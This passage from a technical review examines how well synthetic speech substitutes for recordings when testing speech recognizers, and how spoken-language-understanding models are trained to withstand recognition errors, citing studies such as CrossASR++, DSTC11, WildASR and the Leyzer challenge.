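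Other teams' entries followed the same pattern. *Adapting Text-based Dialogue State Tracker for Spoken Dialogues* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the official scores for 11 submissions from six teams. Joint goal accuracy averaged 31.7% on synthetic speech, 27.0% when people read the text aloud and 26.2% when people rephrased it. But the drop from synthetic to read speech ranged from 0.7 to 8.3 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from a synthetic score would not reliably estimate the score on read speech.

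The order of the systems was more stable. The top five were the same on synthetic and read speech. Only four of the 54 pairs of submissions with different scores changed order, and the two submissions in each of those four pairs were at most three points apart on synthetic speech.

### False alarms in tests of recognizers

Similar overall scores can also hide disagreement about which utterances fail. This matters for tools that use synthetic speech to search for a recognizer's mistakes. One of these is CrossASR, which sends the same synthetic audio to several recognizers and compares their transcripts, a method that software engineers call differential testing. Asyrofi, Yang and Lo (2021), in *CrossASR++*, describe the procedure and an improved version of the tool. Each text has one of three results:

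| Recognizer under test | Other recognizers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| correct | any | success |
| wrong | at least one correct | failure |
| wrong | all wrong | undetermined, because the audio may be bad |

The comparison needs no recordings and filters out audio that no recognizer can transcribe. A language model ranks new texts by how likely they are to cause a failure, so the tool finds more failures in the same time. In a five-hour run with five recognizers, the tool found 2,577 failures with the best ranking model and 1,574 without one.

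The number of failures also depends on which other recognizers are used. With four recognizers, CrossASR++ found 217 failures for DeepSpeech2. After Asyrofi and colleagues added wav2vec 2.0, it found 303, although DeepSpeech2 had not changed. A correct transcript from wav2vec 2.0 can turn an undetermined case into a failure.

If another recognizer transcribes the synthetic audio correctly, the words are recoverable from it, but the recognizer under test might still succeed when a person says them. Lau and colleagues tested this by giving the recognizers human recordings of the same sentences. They counted a recognizer's failure on the synthetic version as a false alarm if that recognizer got the human version right and at least one other recognizer also failed on the synthetic version.

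The paper's summary gives false alarm rates of 21% to 34% across the five recognizers, but the detailed results show 12.7% for Vosk, a lightweight recognizer, and rates within the stated range for the other four. The rate was 17% with Google's speech synthesis service and 32% with eSpeak. These rates are shares of all synthetic test cases, so false alarms make up an even larger share of the failures.

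A recognizer can have a low false alarm rate because it transcribes human speech poorly. A failure on synthetic speech counts as a false alarm only if the recognizer transcribes the human recording correctly. Vosk did poorly on the human recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, so few of its failures on synthetic speech could count as false alarms. Lau and colleagues therefore left Vosk out of their comparison on that dataset.

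They also listened to 500 false alarms. Synthesizers often pronounced a consonant or an ending too weakly, so that "officers" became "offices" and "asked" became "ask". Some errors involved words that sound alike, such as "toll" and "tole". In other cases the synthesizer pronounced a word differently from the human reader, as with the surname "Marley".

Lau and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict, from the text alone, which sentences would cause false alarms in more than half of the 20 combinations of synthesizer and recognizer. It found 96.4% of these sentences and was right about 98.3% of the sentences it flagged. But the training and test sentences came from the same two datasets, and the synthesizers and recognizers were also the same. A team testing short voice commands with newer systems would have to train its own network, which requires human recordings.

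### How many recordings a synthetic test set is worth

Lau and colleagues showed that synthetic and human speech fail on different sentences. Tuncer and colleagues investigated which missing properties cause the disagreement. Their 507 Turkish recordings came from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers record themselves on their own devices, and they made several synthetic copies of each. The copies form a ladder on which each step is meant to bring the speech closer to the original:

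1. One of the synthesizer's built-in voices reads the sentence.
2. The built-in voice closest in pitch to the speaker reads it.
3. A clone of the speaker reads it. The synthesizer copies the voice from a different recording, which software has matched to the same speaker.
4. The cloned speech also gets the channel of the original recording. Software matches its loudness and balance of frequencies, adds background noise from quiet moments in the original, and compresses the result as an MP3.
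5. The clone also speaks at the original speaking rate.

Two more versions help separate the causes. One applies the recording's channel to a built-in voice, without cloning. In the other, the synthesizer clones the voice from the same recording it is imitating, which shows the best that cloning could achieve.

Six recognizers transcribed every version. Tuncer and colleagues express the usefulness of a synthetic set as its "worth" in real recordings. Let $W$ be a recognizer's WER on all the real recordings, $W(S)$ its WER on the synthetic set $S$, and $\hat W(n)$ its WER on $n$ real recordings drawn at random. The worth is the number $n$ for which

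$$E\,|\hat W(n) - W| = |W(S) - W|,$$

with both sides averaged over the recognizers. In other words, a set worth 50 gives an estimate of the WER that is about as accurate as one from 50 random recordings. The typical error of a random sample shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the gap between synthetic and real WER makes a set worth roughly four times as many recordings.

The results for the synthesizer XTTS-v2 were as follows. Sentence agreement is the rank correlation between individual sentences' WERs on synthetic speech and their WERs on real speech.

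| Version | WER minus real WER (points) | Sentence agreement | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in voice | −5.7 | 0.38 | 9 |
| Built-in voice matched in pitch | −7.9 | 0.38 | 5 |
| Built-in voice with channel | −1.8 | 0.35 | 45 |
| Clone | +0.5 | 0.44 | 32 |
| Clone with channel | +5.2 | 0.44 | 19 |
| Clone with channel and speaking rate | +13.5 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Clone from the same recording | +0.5 | 0.51 | 32 |
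| The 507 real recordings | 0 | 1 | 251 |

The real recordings count as only 251 because $W$ comes from a larger set of 743, and the 507 are not a random sample of that set.

Making the synthetic speech more realistic didn't always help. Adding the channel made the built-in voice harder to recognize, which brought its WER close to that of recorded speech. The clone already had some background sound from its source recording, so adding the channel made it too hard to recognize. Matching the speaking rate was worse still, perhaps because XTTS-v2 becomes less intelligible when it changes speed.

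The clones' average difference of +0.5 points understates how much results on them differed from results on real speech. Some recognizers did better on the clones and others did worse, so the differences mostly cancel in the average. The average difference ignoring sign was 3.6 points, which is why the clones were only as useful as 32 recordings.

### Which sentences are hard, and how hard they are

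A synthetic set can reproduce the overall word error rate (WER) of real speech without reproducing its pattern of errors. The reverse is also possible. If synthetic speech had half as many errors as real speech on every sentence, the error counts would correlate perfectly across sentences, but the WER would be half as high.

Two other synthesizers in the study by Tuncer and colleagues came close to these two extremes. Clones from VoxCPM2 had the highest sentence agreement of any version, 0.62, but their WER was 10.2 points too low, so they were worth only three recordings. A built-in voice from Chatterbox was worth 56 recordings, although its sentence agreement was only 0.41.

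Cloning the speaker improved sentence agreement from 0.41 to 0.55 with Chatterbox and from 0.50 to 0.62 with VoxCPM2. The improvement with XTTS-v2 was smaller, and it was not statistically significant for an ordinary clone with six recognizers. Noise and channel effects mainly changed the error level. For example, adding background noise or room echo from standard collections to speech from Piper, another synthesizer, raised its worth from 4 to between 31 and 39 but lowered its sentence agreement from 0.48 to about 0.4.

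The Chatterbox clones with the recordings' channel were the most valuable set, worth 122 recordings with six recognizers (95% confidence interval 49 to 239) and 70 with all 19 in the study. The figure of 122 is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of many versions tested on the same sentences. Both figures are still well above the 9 or 10 recordings that a built-in XTTS voice was worth.

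Cloning also helped on VoxForge, a second collection of Turkish recordings, where the recording sessions identify the speakers. Clones from Chatterbox raised sentence agreement from 0.31 to 0.50 and the synthetic speech's worth from 8 to 52 recordings. Chatterbox's built-in voice was 4.5 points harder than real speech on VoxForge, although it had been much closer to real speech on Common Voice.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the synthesizer's randomness, since even two renderings of the same clone differ in which sentences are hard. Misreadings by the volunteers explain very little of it, as Tuncer and colleagues found clear cases in only five of the 507 recordings. The difference between real and synthetic WER was unrelated to background noise, pauses or speaking rate. It was spread over many sentences and may reflect small details of how a person pronounces a particular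 sentence.

They recommend recording a small sample of real speech, cloning its speakers, and adding the channel only if the cloned speech is still too easy to recognize. The same sample can then be used to estimate how well the synthetic set predicts results on recorded speech. They have not determined how small the sample can be, but the wide confidence intervals suggest that a few dozen recordings would often be too few to choose between similar versions.

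### Children's speech

Synthetic speech is most misleading for speakers whom recognizers transcribe poorly. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildASR, a test set built entirely from human recordings in four languages. To check whether synthetic speech would have been good enough, the team used Qwen3-TTS to generate child speech from the transcripts of their English recordings of children. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic child speech and 21.7% on the real recordings.

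The words were the same, so the difference must come from how they sounded. Tay and colleagues noticed that the synthetic versions had roughly the right pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady articulation. Real child speech was hard for all seven recognizers they tested. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a WER of 18.2%. People reviewing samples from across WildASR had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of the recordings were intelligible.

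Speech recognizers can make fewer errors on synthetic speech than on recordings even when the synthetic voices are cloned from real children. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of children from two English datasets, one of stories told from pictures and one of science lessons. Without further training, a small version of Whisper had a WER of 19.8% and 22.2% on recordings of real children, but 7.7% and 8.2% on the clones. Some of this gap comes from the text, because Goodarzi and colleagues had removed long sentences and fillers such as "um" before synthesis, and the clones did not say the same sentences as the children in the real test sets.

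Tests on synthetic speech can miss errors that occur on real speech. If a recognizer transcribes a synthetic child's voice correctly but fails on a real child's, nothing in the test results indicates a problem. A false alarm takes up a developer's time, but it appears in the results, so someone can check it.

### Ranking recognizers

Synthetic speech is fairly good at ranking recognizers that differ widely. Tuncer and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well each synthetic set preserved the order of all 19 recognizers on recorded speech. The value, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if half of them are, ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. A built-in XTTS voice scored 0.80, which means about one pair in ten was in the wrong order. The Chatterbox clones scored 0.95, or about one pair in forty.

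Other data gives a less favourable picture. Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *2M-BELEBELE*, compared three recognizers on human recordings and on synthetic speech from Meta's MMS system in 22 languages. The ranking changed in 10 of them. Whisper lost first place in five, including French and Spanish:

| Language and speech | Whisper WER (%) | SeamlessM4T WER (%) | MMS WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
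| French, human | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| French, synthetic | 11.3 | 10.8 | 16.6 |
| Spanish, human | 3.4 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Spanish, synthetic | 10.0 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

Some of the ranking changes are unsurprising because the recognizers were almost equally good. On human Spanish speech, for instance, SeamlessM4T and MMS were only 0.1 points apart. But Whisper led by close to three points on human speech in both languages, which is enough to affect a purchasing decision. The study used only one synthesizer and reports no confidence intervals, so it shows that rankings can change but not how often they would with a better synthesizer. The ranking for Turkish stayed the same.

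Public recordings can also be a biased reference. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) examined passages where a benchmark's official transcript differs from the audio. Several recognizers often returned the official transcript when the voice was the original speaker's or a clone of it. Many of them did so less often when a generic voice read the same text. Such a recognizer has adapted to the benchmark, so it can score better on the benchmark's recordings than on new speakers. A team can avoid this bias by comparing synthetic speech with its own unpublished recordings.

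### Regression tests, error rates and failures

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Synthetic speech suits this well because a team can store the audio and rerun it after each update. A mispronounced name, for example, is then the same in both runs, so if the software gives repeatable results, any difference must come from the update. None of these studies tested this use directly, but the DSTC11 results support it, because training on transcripts improved the tracker on both synthetic and human speech. The improvements differed greatly in size, so a synthetic test can flag a change for investigation, but measuring how the change affects users still requires tests with people.

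Absolute error rates are much less reliable, because synthetic speech can be either easier or harder than recorded speech:

| Comparison | Synthetic WER (%) | Recorded WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues, children, Whisper large-v3 | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| Soltau and colleagues, dialogue turns, Whisper | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Kubis and colleagues, SLURP, Whisper | 11.2–11.7 | 16.3 |
| Costa-jussà and colleagues, English, Whisper | 9.8 | 4.5 |
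| Lau and colleagues, audiobooks, average of five recognizers | 27 | 10 |

In the last two rows, the speakers read carefully, mostly in good conditions, and some of the synthesizers are old or weak. In the first three rows, the speakers are children or the recording conditions are less controlled. The synthetic WER alone doesn't show which situation applies, so no general correction is possible.

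Synthetic speech is best used to find candidate failures, which then need checking. In the XTTS-v2 versions that Tuncer and colleagues tested, 23% to 29% of all sentence-recognizer pairs had an error only on the synthetic speech. A person can check a suspicious command by reading it aloud to the recognizer, ideally several times. This removes many false alarms with little effort, but it can't find failures that the synthetic speech never triggered.

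### Applying this to intents and slots

Most of this evidence is about transcription. An assistant can tolerate some of the errors these studies count, so false alarms are probably less common for intents than for transcripts. The difference is likely to be smaller for slots, which tolerate fewer errors.

The idea of worth carries over to scores such as intent accuracy or joint goal accuracy. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the synthetic score is off by $g$, the worth is roughly

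$$n \approx \frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{\pi g^2}.$$

For the DSTC11 tracker trained on transcripts, $p$ is 0.355 on speech read aloud by people and $g$ is 0.058. The whole synthetic test set therefore estimated this tracker's accuracy about as well as 43 independently chosen turns of human speech would. A team that recorded complete dialogues would need somewhat more turns, because turns from the same conversation resemble each other.

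More recently, *VoxMind* (2026) tested a spoken assistant that takes audio directly and calls software tools, using synthetic and recorded versions of 150 requests. Choosing a tool is similar to detecting an intent, and filling in its parameters is similar to filling slots. The assistant chose the right tool for 93.3% of the synthetic versions and 86.0% of the recorded ones. Its parameter accuracy was 67.3% on synthetic speech and 60.7% on recorded speech.

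These gaps amount to 11 and 10 requests, so the second in particular could be partly chance. The speakers also deliberately stuttered, hesitated or recorded in noise in 60 of the 150 recordings, 20 for each condition. The published totals combine these with the 90 ordinary recordings, so they don't show how much of the gap remains when people speak normally.

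## Training language understanding to withstand recognition errors

A round trip can also supply training data. Each transcript keeps the label of the written command it came from, so an NLU model can learn that "send a mail to emmy" is a request to send an email. Researchers also make noisy text without audio, either from tables of words that recognizers confuse or with a language model trained to imitate recognition errors.

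### Ways to make noisy text

Round-trip text contains the recognizer's real errors, but it also reflects the synthesizer's mispronunciations and lacks the hesitations and accents of real users. In *TOD-DA*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to fill some of these gaps. They generated speech in several accents with Google's synthesizer, transcribed it with wav2vec 2.0, and then added fillers, repetitions and self-corrections to the text, as in "a cheaply, nope, moderately priced hotel". They also swapped, dropped and inserted letters.

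A confusion table needs recordings with correct transcripts, but they can come from another application. Wang, Fazel-zarandi and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, use one in three steps:

1. Align each transcript with its reference text.
2. Count how often the recognizer turned each word or short phrase into each other one, including itself.
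3. Split a new command into words and phrases, and replace each with a random draw from its row of the table.

If "four" became "for" in 20 of 100 cases, the simulator makes the same replacement 20% of the time. To simulate a better or worse recognizer, Wang and colleagues change each word's error rate from $w$ to $w'$ so that

$$\frac{1-w'}{1-w} = \frac{1-W'}{1-W},$$

where $W$ and $W'$ are the old and new overall word error rates. Raising the overall rate from 20% to 30%, for example, moves a word with a 40% error rate to 47.5% and a word with a 4% rate to 16%. Hard words stay harder than easy ones. But the table ignores the rest of the sentence, so it can produce replacements that a modern recognizer would reject as implausible.

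The same idea works with smaller units. One method uses a phoneme table to convert the command to sounds, replace some of them, and convert the result back to words, but both conversions add errors of their own. *Robust Unstructured Knowledge Access in Conversational Dialogue with ASR Errors* (Tam, Xu and colleagues, 2022) works with letters. Its method counts which letters replace each other across the alternative words that a recognizer considered at the same point in a recording, so it needs no human transcripts. The resulting simulator turns "wifi" into "wivi" or "wifr". Such non-words are more like the output of wav2vec 2.0 than the output of Whisper.

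A learned generator takes context into account. In *An Approach to Improve Robustness of NLP Systems against ASR Errors*, Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial recognizer on public English recordings and kept about 930,000 pairs of correct and faulty text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to continue each correct sentence with its faulty version. Given "The priest tied the knot", the model can generate "The priest told the knot" or "The priest tied the night". Cui and colleagues discarded versions that sounded too different from the original, measured by phoneme edits divided by the original's phoneme count. Changing "knot" to "night" alters one of 15 phonemes, which gives a score of 0.067.

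They compared several kinds of noise by training a simple intent classifier on clean and noisy text, then testing it on transcripts of recorded speech. The test sets were Fluent Speech Commands and DSTC2, a collection of conversations about restaurants whose transcripts came from a different recognizer.

| Text added to the clean training data | Fluent Speech Commands, accuracy (%) | DSTC2, accuracy (%) |
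|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| Random word edits unrelated to speech | 94.8 | 84.5 |
| Sound-alike words chosen by rule | 94.1 | 84.4 |
| Replacements from a confusion table | 94.6 | 82.5 |
| Output of the GPT-2 generator | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| Real transcripts of the training speech | 98.5 | 86.5 |

The generator achieved about two thirds of the improvement that real transcripts gave on the first dataset and a little over two fifths on the second. Random edits did better than the confusion table on both, so part of the benefit of noisy text is unrelated to speech. A study that compares noisy training only with clean training can't separate this general benefit from robustness to recognition errors.

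### Simulating the audio or only the text

Researchers have long questioned whether the audio step is worth the effort. In *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies*, Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues (2019) compared audio and text methods of simulating recognition errors on 64,830 user turns from MovieBot, an Alexa application for discussing films. The audio method synthesized the text in several voices and dialects, then mixed in real household noise, with the noise level adjusted until the recognizer's WER was close to the real one. For the text method, they used a confusion table built from MovieBot transcripts.

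| | Real transcripts | Noisy synthetic speech | Confusion table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions (% of errors) | 48 | 37 | 53 |
| Insertions (% of errors) | 19 | 5 | 16 |
| Deletions (% of errors) | 33 | 58 | 31 |
| Rise in intent error rate over reference text (%) | 58 | 110 | 93 |
| Rise in slot error rate over reference text (%) | 63 | 77 | 62 |

Both simulations damaged intents too much. Synthetic speech is easier to recognize than these users' speech was, so Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues had to add a lot of background noise to reach the same WER. With that much noise, the recognizer dropped words or returned nothing. A team that adds noise to a round trip should therefore compare the types of error as well as the WER.

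Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues also used each simulation to train an assistant to decide when to ask for clarification. Sixteen people tried both versions and gave them the same average rating, 3.09 out of 5. The researchers recommend the text method because it is simpler and cheaper. It suited them because they had tens of thousands of transcribed turns from the same application. A team with only written commands would have to borrow a table from another domain.

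### Noise that carries over to another recognizer

A model trained on one recognizer's errors may handle another's poorly. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding*, attribute part of this problem to how researchers train error generators. Cui and colleagues kept only sentences with errors, so their generator learned which words one recognizer tends to get wrong and leaves most other words unchanged.

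Let $x$ be a word, $t$ its form in the noisy text, and $z$ a variable that is 1 if the simulator corrupts the word and 0 otherwise. An ordinary generator follows

$$P(t \mid x) = \sum_z P(t \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x).$$

Jung and colleagues replace $P(z \mid x)$ with a constant $P(z)$, so every word has the same chance of corruption, 15% or 21% depending on the task. To choose the replacement word, they multiply the generator's usual word probability by a probability based on pronunciation, which favours errors that many recognizers could make, such as "queue" for "cue".

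They learned the errors from DeepSpeech, an older open-source recognizer, and tested on ASR-GLUE recordings that a different recognizer had transcribed. The table shows accuracy in the heaviest noise. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, in RTE whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive.

| Training noise | QNLI (%) | RTE (%) | SST-2 (%) |
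|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 45.8 | 79.1 |
| Ordinary generator, DeepSpeech errors | 71.0 | 46.4 | 80.9 |
| Jung and colleagues, DeepSpeech errors | 76.9 | 56.6 | 82.4 |
| Ordinary generator, errors of the test recognizer | 74.0 | 53.6 | 84.0 |

The ordinary generator helped little when the recognizer changed. Spreading the errors over all words helped more, and on two of the three tasks it beat a generator trained on the test recognizer. The RTE result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between the two answers would score about 50%. None of these tasks involves intents or slots. The generator corrupts one word at a time, so it rarely produces errors that span a phrase.

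### Training objectives

The simplest way to use noisy text is to add it to the clean training data with the same labels. *Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition*, a 2026 paper on lip reading, notes that researchers usually keep the level of noise fixed instead of increasing it during training.

An alternative is to penalize the model when it interprets the two texts differently. *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System* (Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues, 2020) combines both ideas in one loss. For a reference text $x$, its transcript $\tilde{x}$ and the correct intent $y$,

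$$\mathcal{L} = \varepsilon_1\,\text{CE}(y, x) + \varepsilon_2\,\text{CE}(y, \tilde{x}) + \varepsilon_3\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct intent. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the model assigns the same probabilities to all intents from the reference text and the transcript, and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Suppose the model gives the weather intent a probability of 0.9 from the reference text and 0.3 from the transcript, and the transport intent the rest. The divergence is then about 1.03. With 0.85 from the transcript, it would be only about 0.01.

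Ruan and colleagues tested different weights on a few million Alexa utterances. They publish changes relative to a model trained only on reference text:

| Training | $\varepsilon_1$ | $\varepsilon_2$ | $\varepsilon_3$ | Reference text (%) | Transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text and labelled transcripts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.76 |
| Labelled transcripts only | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3.76 | +1.41 |
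| Reference text and divergence penalty | 1 | 0 | 40 | +0.88 | +4.41 |

The penalty worked better than adding labelled transcripts. It does not use labels, so a team could also apply it to unlabelled pairs of texts. If it were the only training loss, a model could keep it low by giving every command the same intent, but the cross-entropy on reference text prevents this.

Slots need more care, because the transcript may no longer contain the value that the label describes. Take "play welcome to new york by taylor swift", which the recognizer shortens to "play welcome to new by taylor swift". Ruan and colleagues copy the artist label, since that name survived intact, and leave the tags for the damaged song title open. They then maximize the total probability of all tag sequences that agree with the known tags:

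$$P(\mathcal{Y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} p(y \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of those sequences. The model is thus free to tag "welcome to new" as a song or not. In the four Alexa domains they tested, slot F1 on transcripts rose by between 0.9% for music and 10.7% for notifications. They counted only slots whose values the recognizer had transcribed correctly, so these gains say nothing about misspelt names.

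Contrastive learning applies a similar idea to the model's internal representations. The model encodes each reference text as a vector $h_i$ and its transcript as $\tilde{h}_i$. Training then makes each pair more similar to each other than to the other commands in the same batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i, \tilde{h}_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(h_i, \tilde{h}_j)/\tau)}.$$

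Here "sim" is usually the cosine similarity, and a small $\tau$ makes the loss concentrate on the most similar competitors. The loss suits intents better than slots. If the recognizer turned "fifteen minutes" into "fifty minutes", the loss pulls the two commands together, although an assistant must distinguish the two durations. The basic loss also pushes apart two commands with the same intent if they are in the same batch, unless the team treats them as a matching pair.

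### Accuracy on clean text

Ruan and colleagues propose a strict rule, under which a model has become more robust only if it improves on text with errors and gets no worse on text without them. Their own intent model passes. Several other models don't:

| Test | Change on clean text (points) | Change on transcripts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, DSTC2, BERT | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, DSTC2, small network | +6.5 | +3.9 |
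| Jung and colleagues, QNLI, heaviest noise | −4.0 | +6.7 |
| Jung and colleagues, RTE, heaviest noise | −17.9 | +10.7 |
| Jung and colleagues, SST-2, heaviest noise | −2.0 | +3.3 |

If training lowers the score on clean input by $\ell$ points and raises it on noisy input by $g$ points, it improves the average score only when the noisy share of the input exceeds $\ell/(\ell+g)$. That share is about 37% for QNLI and over 60% for RTE. Few assistants would receive input this noisy more than 60% of the time.

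In contrast, Wang and colleagues' small network improved more on clean text than on transcripts. It was trained on four times as many sentences as the baseline, and the extra variety probably helped it learn the task itself. Their larger model, built on BERT, already did the task well and gained almost nothing. Training on noisy text will therefore probably help a large language model fine-tuned today less than the older results suggest, particularly if there is plenty of training data.

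### Keeping the recognizer's alternatives

Training can't restore information that the transcript has lost. Wang and colleagues found that more than 90% of the errors remaining on DSTC2 were common to all four models they compared, whether or not the models had trained on simulated errors. In about 54% of the cases, the transcript shared no words with the reference text, as when "Danish" became "the address". In another 32%, the recognizer had changed the meaning, for example from "no Italian food" to "would like Italian food". A person reading the transcript would also get most of these wrong.

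When a recognizer's top transcript is wrong, the right words may still be among its alternatives. Many recognizers can return a ranked list of alternative transcripts, called an N-best list. A word confusion network condenses this list by grouping the alternatives for each position in the sentence. Tam and colleagues give the example "ok do they (delver | deliver | delo | over | lover | del | dolo)". Each alternative can also have a probability. If "fifteen" had a probability of 0.55 and "fifty" 0.45 in a timer command, an assistant could ask which one the user meant, which it would have no reason to do if it received only a single transcript.

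An NLU model can take such a network as input if the team flattens it into one sequence and marks which words compete for the same position. The model then has to be trained on data that includes these alternatives. A round trip can provide them if the team stores the recognizer's full list of alternatives and not only the top transcript. But the NLU model then depends on the recognizer's internals, which an outside speech service may not reveal.

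### Correcting the transcript first

Park and colleagues' *BTS* and Ziętkiewicz's *Tag and correct*, both described earlier, use a separate correction model and leave the NLU model unchanged. However, correction delays every reply and can introduce errors into correct transcripts. Jung and colleagues cite earlier results in which training on noisy text worked better than correction.

Tam and colleagues avoid the separate step by training one BERT model to correct errors and classify the request at the same time. They corrupt up to two words in each training sentence and minimize

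$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classify}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}.$$

The model had to choose which of 95 topics, such as a hotel's wifi, a user's question was about, a task similar to intent detection. It was tested on transcripts of recorded conversations from DSTC10, a later challenge in the same series. Its first choice was right 79.2% of the time without simulated errors, 83.8% with errors but no correction ($\lambda = 0$), and 93.3% with $\lambda = 0.5$. The test set was half of a collection of only 263 dialogues, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

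Large language models can correct transcripts using knowledge of the situation. If an assistant controls a heater, "feet down" is probably "heat down". But they are unlikely to detect an error that produces a plausible command, and they may wrongly change an unusual name.

In *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI*, Asano, Hassan and colleagues (2025) limit this risk by using a GPT model only in advance, to write different phrasings of the tasks their assistant supports. The assistant, an Alexa application for recipes and home repairs, compares up to five alternative transcripts with these phrasings and with the options it has just offered. If none fits, it looks for an option that sounds similar, which can turn "leaky bathroom for sit" into "leaky bathroom faucet".

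They tested the method on home-repair requests from real users, against an existing method that matches transcripts to known names by spelling and sound:

| | Existing method | Asano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all requests | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Precision, searches | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Precision, choices from a list | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Precision, all requests | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Precision rose for both kinds of request but fell overall, because the new method attempted many more corrections in searches, where most corrections by either method were wrong. The new method found three times as many errors, but nearly two thirds of its corrections were mistaken or unnecessary. In the live version, the assistant therefore asked "Did you mean…?" before acting. Users rated conversations with a successful correction 0.8 to 1 point higher on a five-point scale than those with an uncorrected error.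 Unnecessary questions did not significantly lower the ratings.

### The Leyzer challenge

*Center for Artificial Intelligence Challenge on Conversational AI Correctness* (Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that used round trips for both its training and its test data. The commands came from Leyzer, a set of English, Spanish and Polish assistant commands generated from grammars and covering 20 domains and 186 intents. The organizers synthesized English with FastSpeech 2, Spanish with Tacotron 2 and Polish with VITS, then transcribed everything with Whisper. They left most of the training commands intact so that entrants couldn't simply memorize a list of misrecognized words.

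Nine teams submitted 28 entries. The organizers ranked the entries by exact match, which here required the correct domain, intent and slots. Their baseline used separate XLM-R models for intents and slots.

| | Winner (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all languages | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| Exact match, Polish | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Exact match, Spanish | 88.4 | 59.5 |
| Exact match, English | 56.9 | 68.6 |
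| Intent accuracy | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| Words in slot values | 87.2 | 75.2 |

The winning entry, which Jadczak and Jaworski describe in *Boosting conversational AI correctness by accounting for ASR errors* (2023), is a single multilingual model, mBART, that outputs the domain, intent and slots as one line of text. Because it generates slot values instead of tagging words, it could in principle correct a misspelt value, but it can also introduce errors. In one case the command contained "thornton", but the model output "tornton" and misspelt the domain as "alendar".

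No entry beat the baseline in English, where the best entry reached 62.8%. The winner did especially badly on English commands with numbers written as words. On the 357 commands containing "hundred", its intent accuracy was 42 points below the baseline's.

The overall ranking depends heavily on Spanish. Based on the size of each test set, the winner got about 1,020 more Spanish commands and 110 more Polish ones right than the baseline, but 390 fewer English ones, for a net lead of about 740. Much of that lead comes from a single intent, sending email. The baseline's exact match on that intent's 766 test commands was 76 points lower than the winner's, a difference of about 580 commands. The organizers found that the baseline had trouble with all kinds of slots in such commands, which may have little to do with speech recognition. The published results combine intact and altered commands, so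 they don't show how much each system lost to recognition errors.

### Circular tests

If the same synthesizer and recognizer produce the training and test text, an NLU model can score better by learning the errors these systems typically make. Learning the recognizer's errors is partly legitimate, because an assistant that uses Whisper will keep receiving "ollie" for "olly", and its NLU model should interpret that correctly. The benefit may fade when the recognizer changes, though, and Ruan and colleagues note that Alexa's recognizer is updated regularly. Learning the synthesizer's errors has no such benefit. If Tacotron 2 mispronounces "Amy" as "Emmy", a model can learn to expect "emmy" and score better on the next round trip, but this doesn't help users who pronounce the name correctly.

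The DSTC11 tracker described earlier had this problem. Training it on transcripts of synthetic speech helped much less when people read the text aloud than when the speech was synthetic, even though the recognizer was the same.

A fair test therefore needs recorded speech and, if the recognizer may change, transcripts from an unrelated one. The studies in this section differ in how far they meet these conditions:

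| Study | Source of the training noise | Tested on recorded speech | Tested on another recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leyzer challenge | round trip | no | no |
| Tian and colleagues | round trip and text edits | yes | a related one |
| Ruan and colleagues | recorded speech | yes | no |
| Tam and colleagues | recognizer's alternatives | yes | no |
| Cui and colleagues | generator trained on recorded speech | yes | yes, on DSTC2 |
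| Jung and colleagues | generator trained on recorded speech | yes | yes |

Tian and colleagues come closest to a fair test of round-trip training. Their system won the dialogue-tracking task of DSTC10, which used recorded conversations, with 46.2% joint goal accuracy against 36.1% for the runner-up. But they created their noisy text with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and according to Tam and colleagues, the organizers' recognizer was based on a model of the same kind. The winning system also combined several models and trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial dialogues. Since Tian and colleagues don't report results without the simulated errors, how much the round trip contributed is unknown.

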